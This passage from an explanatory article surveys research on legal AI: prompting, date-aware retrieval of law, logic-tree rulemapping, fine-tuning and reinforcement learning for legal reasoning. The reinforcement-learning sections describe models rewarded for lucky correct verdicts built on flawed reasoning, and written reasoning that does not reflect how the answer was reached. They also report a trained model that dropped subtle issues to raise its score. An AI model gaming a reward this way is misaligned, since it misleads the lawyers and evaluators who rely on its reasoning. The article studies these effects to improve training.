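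A bare question can make a model look much less capable than it is. Given only the section names, GPT-5.5 scored 0.440, below the roughly 0.47 it would have got by always answering "not criminal". With separate steps and retrieved examples, it scored 0.716. It had to answer almost immediately, without written reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

Part of such gains may come from learning how the task defines a right answer. The scheme treats factual claims as not criminally relevant because the post alone doesn't show whether they are true, even though sections 186 and 187 are about factual claims. If the labels follow the same rule, a model that applies the law correctly would lose points for flagging a defamatory lie until it was shown the scheme.

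Gnadt and colleagues also fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. It scored 0.741, up from 0.659 with its best prompt and level with the carefully prompted 26-billion-parameter model. But the fine-tuned model found only 43% of the criminal posts, while the larger model with its best retrieval prompt found 74%. Of the posts the fine-tuned model flagged, 70% were criminal, compared with fewer than half of those the larger model flagged. For a first screening before human review, the larger model would be the better choice because it misses fewer criminal posts.

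### When the law has changed

Legal text in a prompt helps only if it is the version that governs the case. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with 312 questions on six German statutes. A language model drafted the questions from successive versions of the same provisions, and experts validated them. The questions cover two possible errors, applying a rule that the legislature replaced after the model's training and applying today's rule to an older case.

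In one question, a tenant emails an objection to the termination of a lease on 20 February 2025, and the landlord insists on a signed letter. Section 574b of the Civil Code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email is now enough, so the objection is valid. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from an apparently drunk driver in March 2017 although a judge is available. The rule that lets the police order this themselves for certain traffic offences took effect on 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful.

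The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two retrieval systems that extract the date of the events and search only the versions of the law in force on that date. From memory, they did very badly on law that had changed since their training. Both date-filtered systems substantially improved answers to every type of question. Web search did not help reliably, and in the older cases it drew the models towards current law, perhaps because most websites show only the current text.

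Models make the second error even when they can recognise the old law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. They tested nine models on samples of these, asking for the applicable provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new Code governed the case and below 25% when an older statute did. Yet the models identified the version of a quoted provision at least 88% of the time and answered more than 80% of questions about the transition rules correctly.

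Short hints about which law applies at what time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 14% to about 50% on the old-law cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 from about 2% to between 10% and 15%. A hint is worth including, but removing the wrong version of the law from the prompt helps much more.

Strict date filters can also exclude the law that applies. The Chinese transition rules sometimes apply the new Code to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. Under section 2 of the German Criminal Code, the offender benefits from a milder law that takes effect between the act and the judgment. A filter set to the date of the act would leave that law out.

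### Fixing the order outside the model

Even with the right version in the prompt, the model still decides which steps to take and whether to follow its own findings. Rulemapping, a method that German courts and agencies have used for more than twenty years, gives that job to a program. A lawyer draws the provision as a tree of conditions joined by "and" and "or". In the newer version, a language model answers yes or no at the individual end points, each with its own short legal explanation, and the program computes the result. For the first part of section 130(1), the tree amounts to

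(incites hatred ∨ calls for violence) ∧ suited to disturb the public peace ∧ (protected group ∨ section of the population ∨ individual member).

In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) applies it to a post demanding that ethnic Germans be "wiped out and replaced". The post calls for violence, and Germans are a protected group. But according to the commentary he follows, hostility to the majority population is not suited to disturbing the public peace within the meaning of the section. Because this one requirement is not met, the section does not apply.

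The experiment used 868 posts on which two lay annotators agreed. It compared the tree with a bare question and with a long prompt that gave the statute, the definitions and the order of steps in words. In each cell, the first figure is precision, the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and the second is recall, the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

| Model | Bare question | Law and steps in the prompt | Logic tree |
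|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (open) | 35% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 86% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37% / 91% | 34% / 99% | 83% / 84% |
| o1 | 34% / 100% | 36% / 100% | 80% / 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 28% / 100% | 37% / 93% | 48% / 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 34% / 95% | 37% / 94% | 75% / 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% / 97% | 29% / 100% | 73% / 14% |

For the first three models, the tree more than halved the share of false alarms and led to few additional missed posts, while the same scheme in words barely helped two of them. Some of the false alarms involved Holocaust denial, which a different paragraph of section 130 covers. The other three did less well. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts, because a single wrong "no" on a required element is enough to classify a post as not punishable.

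The gain may be overstated. The reference labels came from applying a logical formula to the annotators' answers on each element, which favours a system built the same way, as with the Aethis rule engine. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, only nine of which were punishable, the best precision was 62%. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group. Dividing the question into steps is not enough by itself, since Ludwig and colleagues did so on posts from the same collection and got poor results, though with older models. The tree took one researcher about eight hours to build and refine, which is a lot for one exam case but little for a provision that a platform applies thousands of times a day.

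A tree of this kind checks one provision, but a criminal-law opinion sometimes has to change course. If B survived the stabbing, the examination would have to move from a completed killing to an attempt. *Embedding Doctrinal Evaluation Logic in Legal AI* (Herrmann and Breitinger, 2026) proposes a design that handles such changes. Each element is a node, and separate rules determine which node comes next. One rule requires a result before anyone examines causation, and another places intent before any further subjective elements. The language model would assess individual nodes as satisfied, not satisfied or unresolved, but would never choose the next one.

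In one example, a suspect threatens to publish private images unless the victim pays, and the victim refuses. The threat is established, but extortion also requires a result, which is missing. The system therefore skips causation, moves to the branch for attempted extortion and records that the form of intent is still unresolved. This shows an investigator which evidence is missing.

Most of these path rules are not in the statute. About 75 hours of work on the general part of the Criminal Code yielded only some 40 usable rules. Another 61 hours on 134 pages of a textbook brought the model to 161 nodes and 272 rules. So a prompt with the complete text of sections 211 and 212 still leaves out most of the order in which a lawyer examines them. Nobody has implemented or tested the design yet, and it has no method for resolving conflicts between rules.

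### The judgement left inside each step

Explicit steps matter for checking a legal decision as well as for getting it right. In *KI in der Rechtsprüfung* (2026), Herrmann and Breitinger argue that a legal decision needs reasons that others can check, and that a prompt describes the structure of an examination without enforcing it. A system may correctly find that someone took another person's property, skip checking whether they intended to appropriate it, and still produce a plausible conviction for theft. Logging each step separately makes the omission visible.

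The main objection, which the article cites from the legal scholars Gless and Wohlers, is that subsumption always involves evaluation, context and justification, which a formal scheme cannot capture. Herrmann and Breitinger accept this for older rule-based systems and respond by having a language model carry out the individual steps. That preserves the order of examination but, as with the Aethis engine, leaves the hardest judgements to the model.

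The quality of those judgements varied widely in the results on section 130. With definitions in the prompt, Qwen 2 reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether a post called for violence, but only 0.03 on whether it incited hatred. Laypeople also find the second question much harder.

Someone also has to decide which questions the scheme contains. In the case of A and B, some scholars would ask whether A betrayed B's trust, and adding that question could change murder to *Totschlag*. Herrmann and Breitinger suggest that a system should show such a dissenting view as a second path with its own reasons, and leave lawyers to set the standard for choosing between the two paths.

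## Fine-tuning on statutes and worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning is meant to build the statutes, the definitions and the order of examination into the model's parameters, so that a prompt doesn't have to supply them with every question.

### One training step

Take the variant of the murder case in which B is awake and forewarned. The question contains these facts, and the sample answer is a full opinion that ends in liability for *Totschlag*. Training on this example works as follows:

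1. The software feeds the question and the sample answer into the network together. At each position in the answer, the network computes a probability for the token that comes next in the sample.
2. The software adds up the loss, L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and yₜ is the answer token at position t. The tokens of the question usually don't count towards the loss.
3. For each trainable weight, the software calculates how the loss would change if the weight grew slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

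Suppose only the last word of the answer remains, and the scores are those from the earlier softmax example, 1.2 for "Totschlag" and 2.0 for "Mord". "Totschlag" then has a probability of 0.31 and a loss of −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17. Raising the score of "Totschlag" or lowering that of "Mord" reduces the loss, at a rate of 0.69 in both cases. If the software could change the two scores directly, a step size of 0.5 would move them to about 1.55 and 1.66 and raise the probability of "Totschlag" to 0.47.

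But training on this example changes weights that the model also uses for every other answer. It can therefore make "Totschlag" more likely in other stabbing cases, including those with a sleeping victim, unless the training data also contain such cases.

The loss also weights all tokens equally. The name of the offence may take up only a handful of tokens in a 2,000-token solution, so a model can lower its loss substantially by learning the phrases of the opinion style while still choosing the wrong offence. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so it gets no practice in continuing after its own mistakes.

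### LoRA

Updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts 16 · (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full matrix. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the original paper reports that the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and reduced memory use to a third.

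The saving limits what training can change, because BA can alter the matrix along at most 16 independent directions. A higher rank allows changes along more directions but requires training more parameters.

### Matching the data to the failure

The right training data depend on which error a model makes.

| Failure | Suitable training data | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Questions on statutes and definitions | The model recites the rule but does not apply it |
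| Confusing similar offences | Cases that differ in one decisive fact | The model learns a word that usually accompanies an offence |
| Skipped elements | Full solutions that examine every element | The model copies the structure and fills it with unsupported statements |

Statute text is the easiest training material to obtain, and *LegalOne* trains a model to complete provisions from their article numbers. But the models in the Indian study could already quote the sections they failed to apply, so more training in reciting statutes would probably not have helped them.

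*JUREX-4E* (2025) tests models on 13,962 Chinese cases from three pairs of similar offences, including fraud and extortion. A collection like this could also be used to train models to tell such offences apart. However, two real cases usually differ in many ways besides the decisive fact. Invented pairs would isolate that fact better, for example two stabbings that differ only in whether the victim was asleep or forewarned.

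In *TermGPT*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on contrasts between legal terms. Technical terms make up 0.08% of the text in their source, a collection of Chinese bar-exam questions, so ordinary training gives them little weight. The team linked sentences that contained the same or similar terms and had a language model turn them into multiple-choice questions, with the confusable terms as wrong options. After ordinary fine-tuning, they added a second stage that penalised wrong terms. The loss is −log p for the right term and −log(1 − p) for a wrong term in the same place, where p is the probability the model assigns to that term. The penalty therefore grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong term.

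The model answered 83.4% of the legal questions correctly with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Adding the contrasts raised this to 85.8%, eliminating about one error in seven. Two much larger models without this training scored higher, at 88.4% and 89.4%. The questions covered civil, commercial and economic law, so the result is only indirect evidence for criminal offences.

Full solutions are the obvious material for training models not to skip elements. *GPBam* (2026) collects German public-law cases with detailed model solutions from an exam course in Passau. It argues that solutions should be assessed as whole documents because hypothesis, definition, subsumption and result recur for every issue. The same reasoning favours training on whole solutions.

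Worked solutions are scarce, so *JPO* (2026) has a stronger model write the reasoning for cases that come only with facts and a result. A smaller model is then trained to reproduce the reasoning and the result. According to *JPO*, this teaches the format but does not guarantee legally grounded reasoning. If the stronger model fails to check whether A knew that B was defenceless, the smaller one learns to omit that step too.

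### Questions generated from German statutes

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested training on German statutes in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*. They took provisions from the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the Basic Law, and had GPT-4 write questions and answers about them in two ways.

The simple way was a single prompt asking for questions that arise from a provision. It produced 15,734 pairs, which the team used unfiltered. The other way asked for four levels of difficulty. Section 857 of the Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir, illustrates them:

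- Level 1 asks about the provision itself: what happens to a person's possession after death?
- Level 2 is a client's question that doesn't name the law. A sole heir asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he has access to his late brother's belongings.
- Level 3 is a short case. A tenant has died, the flat is locked, and an acquaintance removes valuables, arguing that the heir has not yet taken possession of them.
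- Level 4 needs several provisions. In the example, a spouse dies during divorce proceedings after a creditor has seized property.

A reviewing model then compared each pair with the provision. It discarded a pair if the question could not be answered from the text, if the answer went beyond the text, or if the pair repeated another. Of 31,777 pairs, 23,905 remained. Bashir and colleagues report that most rejections were at the two lower levels, but level 3 had the highest rejection rate, at 37%. Surprisingly, all 441 pairs at level 4, the hardest type, passed. Only about a fifth of the training pairs applied law to a case.

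The team trained LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with rank-16 LoRA, each for nine to ten hours on one GPU. The Civil Code questions came from sections not in the training data. A second set of questions came with passages from legal web pages, including irrelevant text. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers.

| Model and training data | Civil Code, open | Civil Code, multiple choice | Web passages, open | Web passages, multiple choice |
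|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, untuned | 39.2% | 64.0% | 43.0% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, simple data | 37.6% | 64.2% | 35.4% | 59.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, graded data | 59.2% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 36.8% | 67.0% | 38.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, simple data | 46.6% | 67.1% | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, graded data | 76.4% | 75.1% | 54.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.7% | 78.8% | 77.2% | 72.0% |

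Training on the graded data raised every score. Gemma gained almost 40 points on open questions about the Civil Code, passing GPT-5, but only eight points on multiple choice. It can't have learnt the tested sections from the new data, because the team had left them out. Training may have made it better at recalling law it had seen earlier. It may also have taught the model to answer briefly and cite a section, as the judge expected. The much smaller gain on multiple choice, where style doesn't count, suggests that much of the improvement on open questions came from the form of the answers.

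The simple data lowered LLaMA's open score on web passages from 43.0% to 35.4%, although Gemma improved slightly with the same data. A typical simple question asks which provision governs the inheritance of possession, and the answer is just the section number. Many such examples could teach a model to name a section instead of using the passage it is given. Unfiltered pairs may also contain answers that the statute does not support. Bashir and colleagues blame the naive generation, but the two sets differ in size, question types and filtering, so the experiment does not show which of these caused LLaMA's drop.

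Keeping strictly to the statute text is a disadvantage in the case of A and B. Section 211 names perfidy but doesn't define it, and GPT-4 had instructions to add no case law or commentary. A training answer that followed those instructions could not explain why a sleeping person counts as unsuspecting. The study also doesn't test criminal law separately.

### SteuerLLM

German tax law requires exact citations and calculations as well as subsumption. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) adapts Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, to this field.

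They added eight new layers between the existing ones, bringing the model to 28 billion parameters, and froze the original layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, and some of the matrices in the new layers started at zero, so these layers at first passed their input on almost unchanged. The enlarged model therefore initially behaved much like the old one. Training then adjusted the new layers and the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back.

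The data started with about 1,800 real exam questions from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. For each question, software searched the web for relevant legal sources, and a language model wrote an answer from them or reported that they were insufficient. The model then wrote three new questions, which went through the same process. Removing duplicates and failed answers left 485,092 question-answer pairs. Training began with 6.3 billion tokens of German text and continued with about 1.5 million tax-law questions and answers, some of them from a private collection.

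The team also built a test, SteuerEx, from 115 exam questions. It divides the professors' solutions into 752 legal statements worth 0.5 to 13 points each, 1,035.5 in total. GPT-4o checks the answer against each statement separately and can give partial credit. The models had no access to statutes or search.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 39% |
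| SteuerLLM | 28 | 28% |
| SteuerLLM without private data | 28 | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 22% |
| Mistral Small, the starting model | 24 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 19% |

SteuerLLM scored eight points higher than its starting model and beat general models more than twice its size. Wind and colleagues conclude that specialised data and architecture matter more than size. The eight-point gain supports the claim about data, but the team did not train the same model on the same data with LoRA, so the contribution of the new layers is unknown. The far larger DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was still 11 points ahead.

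The public version of SteuerLLM, trained without the private data, scored about the same as the untuned Gemma-3-27B. It scored five points below the full SteuerLLM, a difference that could be due to chance. The training questions came from the same university as the test, so part of SteuerLLM's gain may come from familiarity with that university's exams.

No version scored close to the average student. Students averaged between 54% and 63% in the six areas of tax law, and SteuerLLM between 13% and 49%. The grading of single statements is also uncertain. When three people with a background in tax law or tax software graded the same 20 statements, they all agreed on only three. GPT-4o's scores followed the human averages fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

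### When a newer model makes the training unnecessary

A gain from fine-tuning can lose its value when the next generation of models appears. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, had models extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine judgments on traffic accidents. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2 70B's score from 61.7% to 79.4%, although the paper's conclusion gives the starting score as 58.9%. The untuned LLaMA-3 8B, a newer model with about a ninth of the parameters, reached 76.6%, only about three answers fewer on the 120-item test.

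Both models are old, but the study's result on training data is still useful. The first training set had 1,120 examples, including some whose answer did not appear in the supplied passage. After the team removed these, 861 examples remained, and accuracy rose by a further 9.4 points. An example whose answer is missing from the text trains a model to make one up. A worked solution that relies on a fact missing from the case, such as A's wait in the hall, would likewise train a model to invent facts.

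Fine-tuning also made the models less likely to invent information when a passage didn't contain what was requested. On such passages, LLaMA-2 7B improved by about 48 percentage points and the 70B model by about eight. However, the fine-tuned models were more cautious and missed a substantial share of the information that was present.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Adding new law through fine-tuning can make a model less reliable on law it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this effect with short factual questions, such as where a place is located. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown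 facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learnt unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. The team described the relationship with a simple formula,

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learnt, each as a share of the training set. Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

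When a model was fine-tuned only on facts it did not know, its accuracy was 37.5% when training stopped at the best point. Accuracy fell to 25.8% when training continued until the model had learnt the whole set. On questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, the longer training reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model had lost access to knowledge it once had.

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, and so does removing unknown facts from the training set. Another option is to keep the unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this cut wrong answers from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. This is often worthwhile for legal work, since a lawyer can look up a missing answer more easily than spot a false one.

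That experiment used one model and very short answers. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the same idea with invented biographies, mainly on a small Qwen model, so that they could control exactly what the model knew. They replaced all the training facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, with unknown ones. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and accuracy on other types fell too. The damage was greater when all the facts of a type were unknown than when only some were.

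Dang and colleagues also found that the model attended less to the person's name in the question after training. Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors. The harm spread mostly to questions with similar wording, whether or not they were similar in meaning.

Neither experiment used legal material, but a training set made up entirely of sections from India's new criminal code would resemble the worst case, in which the facts are completely unknown to the model. Its questions would also share most of their wording with questions about the old code. Mixing in provisions the model already knows would be a sensible precaution, although neither study tested this on statutes.

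### Forgetting and outdated law

Bashir and colleagues checked whether legal training had harmed general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, LLaMA fell from 68.1% to 67.1% and Gemma from 71.6% to 71.0%. On school science questions, Gemma improved by two to three points. They conclude that the models kept their general abilities.

Tests of this kind can miss other losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on 60,000 examples, half of them legal, and compared many kinds of behaviour before and after. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

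For the Llama models, the loss across languages reached 29.4%. Their scores for reasoning quality, including the number of steps, also declined. Citation accuracy fell by 4.6% to 8.2%, depending on the model family. A model that reasons in fewer steps may skip more elements of an offence, so this kind of forgetting could cause the failure that the training is meant to fix.

An equally large set of general examples caused similar losses, so the damage wasn't specific to legal data. LoRA didn't solve the problem, because a higher rank brought larger gains in law but preserved less of the old abilities. However, LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged, so a user can switch off the addition for other work.

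Fine-tuning does not always cause forgetting. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on contracts with LoRA, and the model's average score on a few related legal tasks fell only from 91.9% to between 90.9% and 91.7%. The paper rightly presents this as evidence against severe forgetting on those tasks, not as evidence of better legal reasoning.

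New legislation creates the opposite problem, because the model retains the old rule. Worked solutions from 2024 would teach it that a tenant's objection to a termination needs a signed letter, a requirement that ended in 2025. Replacing a rule in the weights takes new training data, with the risks just described, whereas a statute in a prompt can be replaced directly. One of Bashir's test passages concerns a rule that protected tenants who could not pay their rent between April and June 2020 because of the pandemic. If a training answer left out the dates, a model could apply that protection to rent missed today.

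### Correct answers or subsumption

Most of these scores count correct answers. Bashir's open questions check whether the answer is factually right, and Sun's test checks whether the model picks the right option. *ALARB* (2025) trains Gemma 3 12B to write a court's reasoning from the facts and the applicable regulations, but then measures how well the model predicts the verdict. A model could improve on all three tests and still skip the same elements of an offence.

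SteuerEx is the best of these tests for subsumption because an answer that omits a required step loses the points for that step. SteuerLLM earned partial credit, rather than almost nothing, more often than smaller general models did, which suggests that its answers included more of the required steps. However, answers also earn points for citations and calculations, and the results are broken down by area of tax law, not by type of statement, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from tying facts to legal elements.

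A fine-tuned model can also score better because it has learned to prefer one verdict. *PROSE* (2026), which deals with models that are too ready to convict, points out that a single prediction cannot reveal such a preference, and therefore uses matched cases. If most killings in a set of exam solutions are murders, training on them could make a model answer "murder" more often and so score well on similar exams. The paired test, in which B is asleep in one case and forewarned in the other, would expose this preference.

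The tests without statutes also do not settle whether training was worth the effort. SteuerLLM might have lost its lead over the general models if all of them had received the relevant provisions. Bashir's questions with web passages are better evidence, because the models were given legal text and still improved after training. *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (Wang and Savelka, 2026) covers a related task, finding sentences in court decisions that explain a statutory term. Prompted general models got the best results, ahead of smaller fine-tuned ones.

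A small fine-tuned model that only matches a large prompted one, as in the German competition on criminal posts, may still be enough for an office with little hardware.

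## Training by reward on legal reasoning

Reinforcement learning scores solutions the model wrote itself, so unlike supervised fine-tuning, it gives the model practice in continuing after its own mistakes. But the model learns whatever raises the score, so if the score measures the wrong thing, the subsumption may not improve.

### Four solutions to the case of A and B

Most of the legal experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. One training step works as follows:

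1. The model writes several different solutions to the same case, often eight.
2. A program or an LLM judge gives each solution i a reward rᵢ.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's mean r̄ and standard deviation σ. The result is the solution's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.
4. The software changes the weights so that the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and those of solutions with a negative advantage less so. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its original version.

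Suppose the model writes four solutions to the case of A and the sleeping B, and a verdict of murder earns a reward of 1 and any other verdict earns 0. If only the first and last solutions conclude that it was murder, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so σ is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four solutions reached the same verdict, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the case. With GRPO, the model therefore learns from cases that it gets right only some of the time.

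Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. According to *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for training models on formally verified law, this roughly halves the memory needed.

### A flawed subsumption with a full reward

Suppose the first of the four solutions is sound, while the fourth relies on an invented rule that the law presumes conscious exploitation whenever the victim is asleep. Both conclude that the offence is murder, so both have an advantage of +1, and training makes the invented rule more probable along with the rest of the text. The second solution establishes every element of perfidy but then wrongly concludes that section 212 applies, so training makes all its correct steps less probable.

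The reward can instead give half a point for the correct verdict and half for sound reasoning. If the third solution fails on both counts, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, so training no longer reinforces the invented rule.

Research on general reasoning suggests that such lucky answers are common. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the correct answers from various models. In a simulated training run, that share stayed around 30% while accuracy rose. Correct answers with flawed reasoning helped the models improve quickly at first but held them back later.

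*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. On some tasks, cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. On 17 tasks, training on outcomes made it harder for a separate checker to work out the answer from the reasoning. A model trained only on verdicts could therefore write an opinion that has little to do with how it reached the verdict.

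Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Correctness* that training directly on scores for each reasoning step is unstable. They instead used the scores to select training examples, keeping correct answers with highly rated steps and wrong answers with poorly rated steps. This improved both the answers and the reasoning.

### LEGIT and its trees of issues

To reward legal reasoning, researchers need to know which steps a case requires. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, took these steps from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, a collection they call LEGIT. They left out cases where the judge has discretion over the outcome, so each final order is either right or wrong.

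A language model turned each judgment into a tree. The plaintiff's claim and the court's final order are at the top. Each issue below them contains one party's argument and the court's conclusion on it, and may split into further issues.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer after a death. The policy covers the death only if it resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. The small model EXAONE-3.5-7.8B never listed these three conditions. A paramedic's report misled OpenAI's o3 into concluding that the person had choked to death.

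An answer earns 5 points for the right final order. If the tree has N issues below the top, the answer also earns 2/N points for each of them it mentions and another 3/N for each it decides correctly. The best of 12 models, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 out of 10. Newer models would probably score higher.

Models decided an issue in the tree correctly much less often when they had missed all its sub-issues or got one of them wrong. The drop was larger for wrong sub-issues than for missing ones. Hard cases may cause errors at both levels, so this does not prove that errors on sub-issues led to errors on the larger issue. But such a link is plausible, because the answer to the larger issue legally depends on the answers to its sub-issues.

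Lee and colleagues then trained two versions of the open-weight Gemma-3-4B with GRPO. They rewarded one only for the final order and the other for its full LEGIT score. Gemma-3-27B graded the answers during training and Gemini-2.0-Flash graded the test answers, so the model could not score well merely by adapting to one grader.

| Model | LEGIT score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 4.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B, reward for the final order | 4.31 |
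| Gemma-3-4B, reward for the full score | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, untrained | 4.82 |

The full reward produced more correct final orders than the reward for final orders alone. It also scored higher on the test that uses the same rubric, as might be expected. The first result is the best evidence so far that rewarding legal reasoning also improves the outcome, although the team ran each version only once. Grading every issue raised the training time from 18.6 to 41.6 hours.

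### The issues that the model stopped mentioning

After training on the full score, the model decided more issues correctly but mentioned fewer overall. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learnt to keep to straightforward issues and avoid subtle ones that could make its higher-level conclusions wrong.

This is surprising because the scoring rule gives the model 2/N points even for an issue that it mentions but gets wrong. Leaving the issue out raises the expected score only if it makes the final order more likely to be right. With seven issues, the model loses 2/7 ≈ 0.29 points by leaving one out. The final order is worth 5 points, so raising the chance of getting it right by six percentage points would offset the loss.

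In a criminal-law opinion, this would again mean skipping an element of the offence. A model might stop discussing whether A consciously exploited B's defencelessness because the discussion sometimes leads it to the wrong verdict. A rubric could counter this by withholding the points for the verdict whenever the model skips a required element, but Lee's team did not test such a rule.

Putting retrieved statutes and precedents in the prompt raised the score by about 0.4 points and improved both coverage and correctness. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest combining retrieval with reinforcement learning, though they only tested the two separately.

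### LegalOne's three stages

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model already writes some of the time. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two other stages before reinforcement learning. It trains Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for Chinese law.

The first stage continued ordinary next-token training on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal. To limit forgetting while the learning rate was rising, the team started mainly with texts the model could already predict well. They multiplied the weight of these texts by e⁵ ≈ 148, which raised their share of the mixture from the 20% used later to about 97%.

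In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model wrote the reasoning for real cases in five steps: finding the facts, identifying the issues, retrieving the rules, applying them and drawing the conclusion. It could consult statutes and instructions from legal experts. Another step then merged the pieces into one chain of thought and removed all mention of the sources so that the student model would learn to answer without them.

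If the teacher looked up a rule that the student model doesn't know, that last step trains the student to state the rule from memory anyway. Gekhman's experiments suggest that this makes a model less reliable. The first stage may reduce this risk, because the model has already read a great deal of law by then.

The third stage used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on five tasks of increasing difficulty.

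| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Recite a provision from its name or number | Word overlap with the official text |
| Name every provision that applies to the facts | F1 score |
| Answer a question about a case with 16 options | Right or wrong |
| Predict the judgment | An LLM judge compares it with the real one |
| Draft a court document | Rubric |

With 16 options, a random guess is right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% with four, so the model is rewarded less often for guessing. In the second task, a provision counts as a match if its word-overlap score with the correct one exceeds 0.5. Two similar offences can share that much wording, so the model could be rewarded for the wrong one.

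Li and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on JEC-QA, a set of Chinese bar exam questions, and on LexEval, which covers a wide range of legal tasks. The first row shows the official Qwen3 models of the same sizes.

| Training | JEC-QA: 1.7B | 4B | 8B | LexEval: 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official Qwen3 | 28.1 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 26.3 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 44.8 | 59.7 | 63.7 |
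| Continued training and fine-tuning | 39.8 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| All three stages | 41.2 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 71.2 |

After all three training stages, the 8B model beat GPT-5 on JEC-QA (59.4) and nearly matched it on LexEval (71.8). Kimi-K2-thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, scored higher on both, at 65.3 and 72.8. Continued training helped the smallest model most. Without it, that model did worse after fine-tuning than the official version.

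Reinforcement learning added 1.5 to 6.0 points. Larger models gained more on JEC-QA, but the smallest model gained most on LexEval, which does not fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models gain more from this training. The 8B model's score on a mathematics test also rose from 65.6 to 73.2 in this stage, although all the training tasks were legal. The team attributes this rise to logical skills that legal and mathematical problems share.

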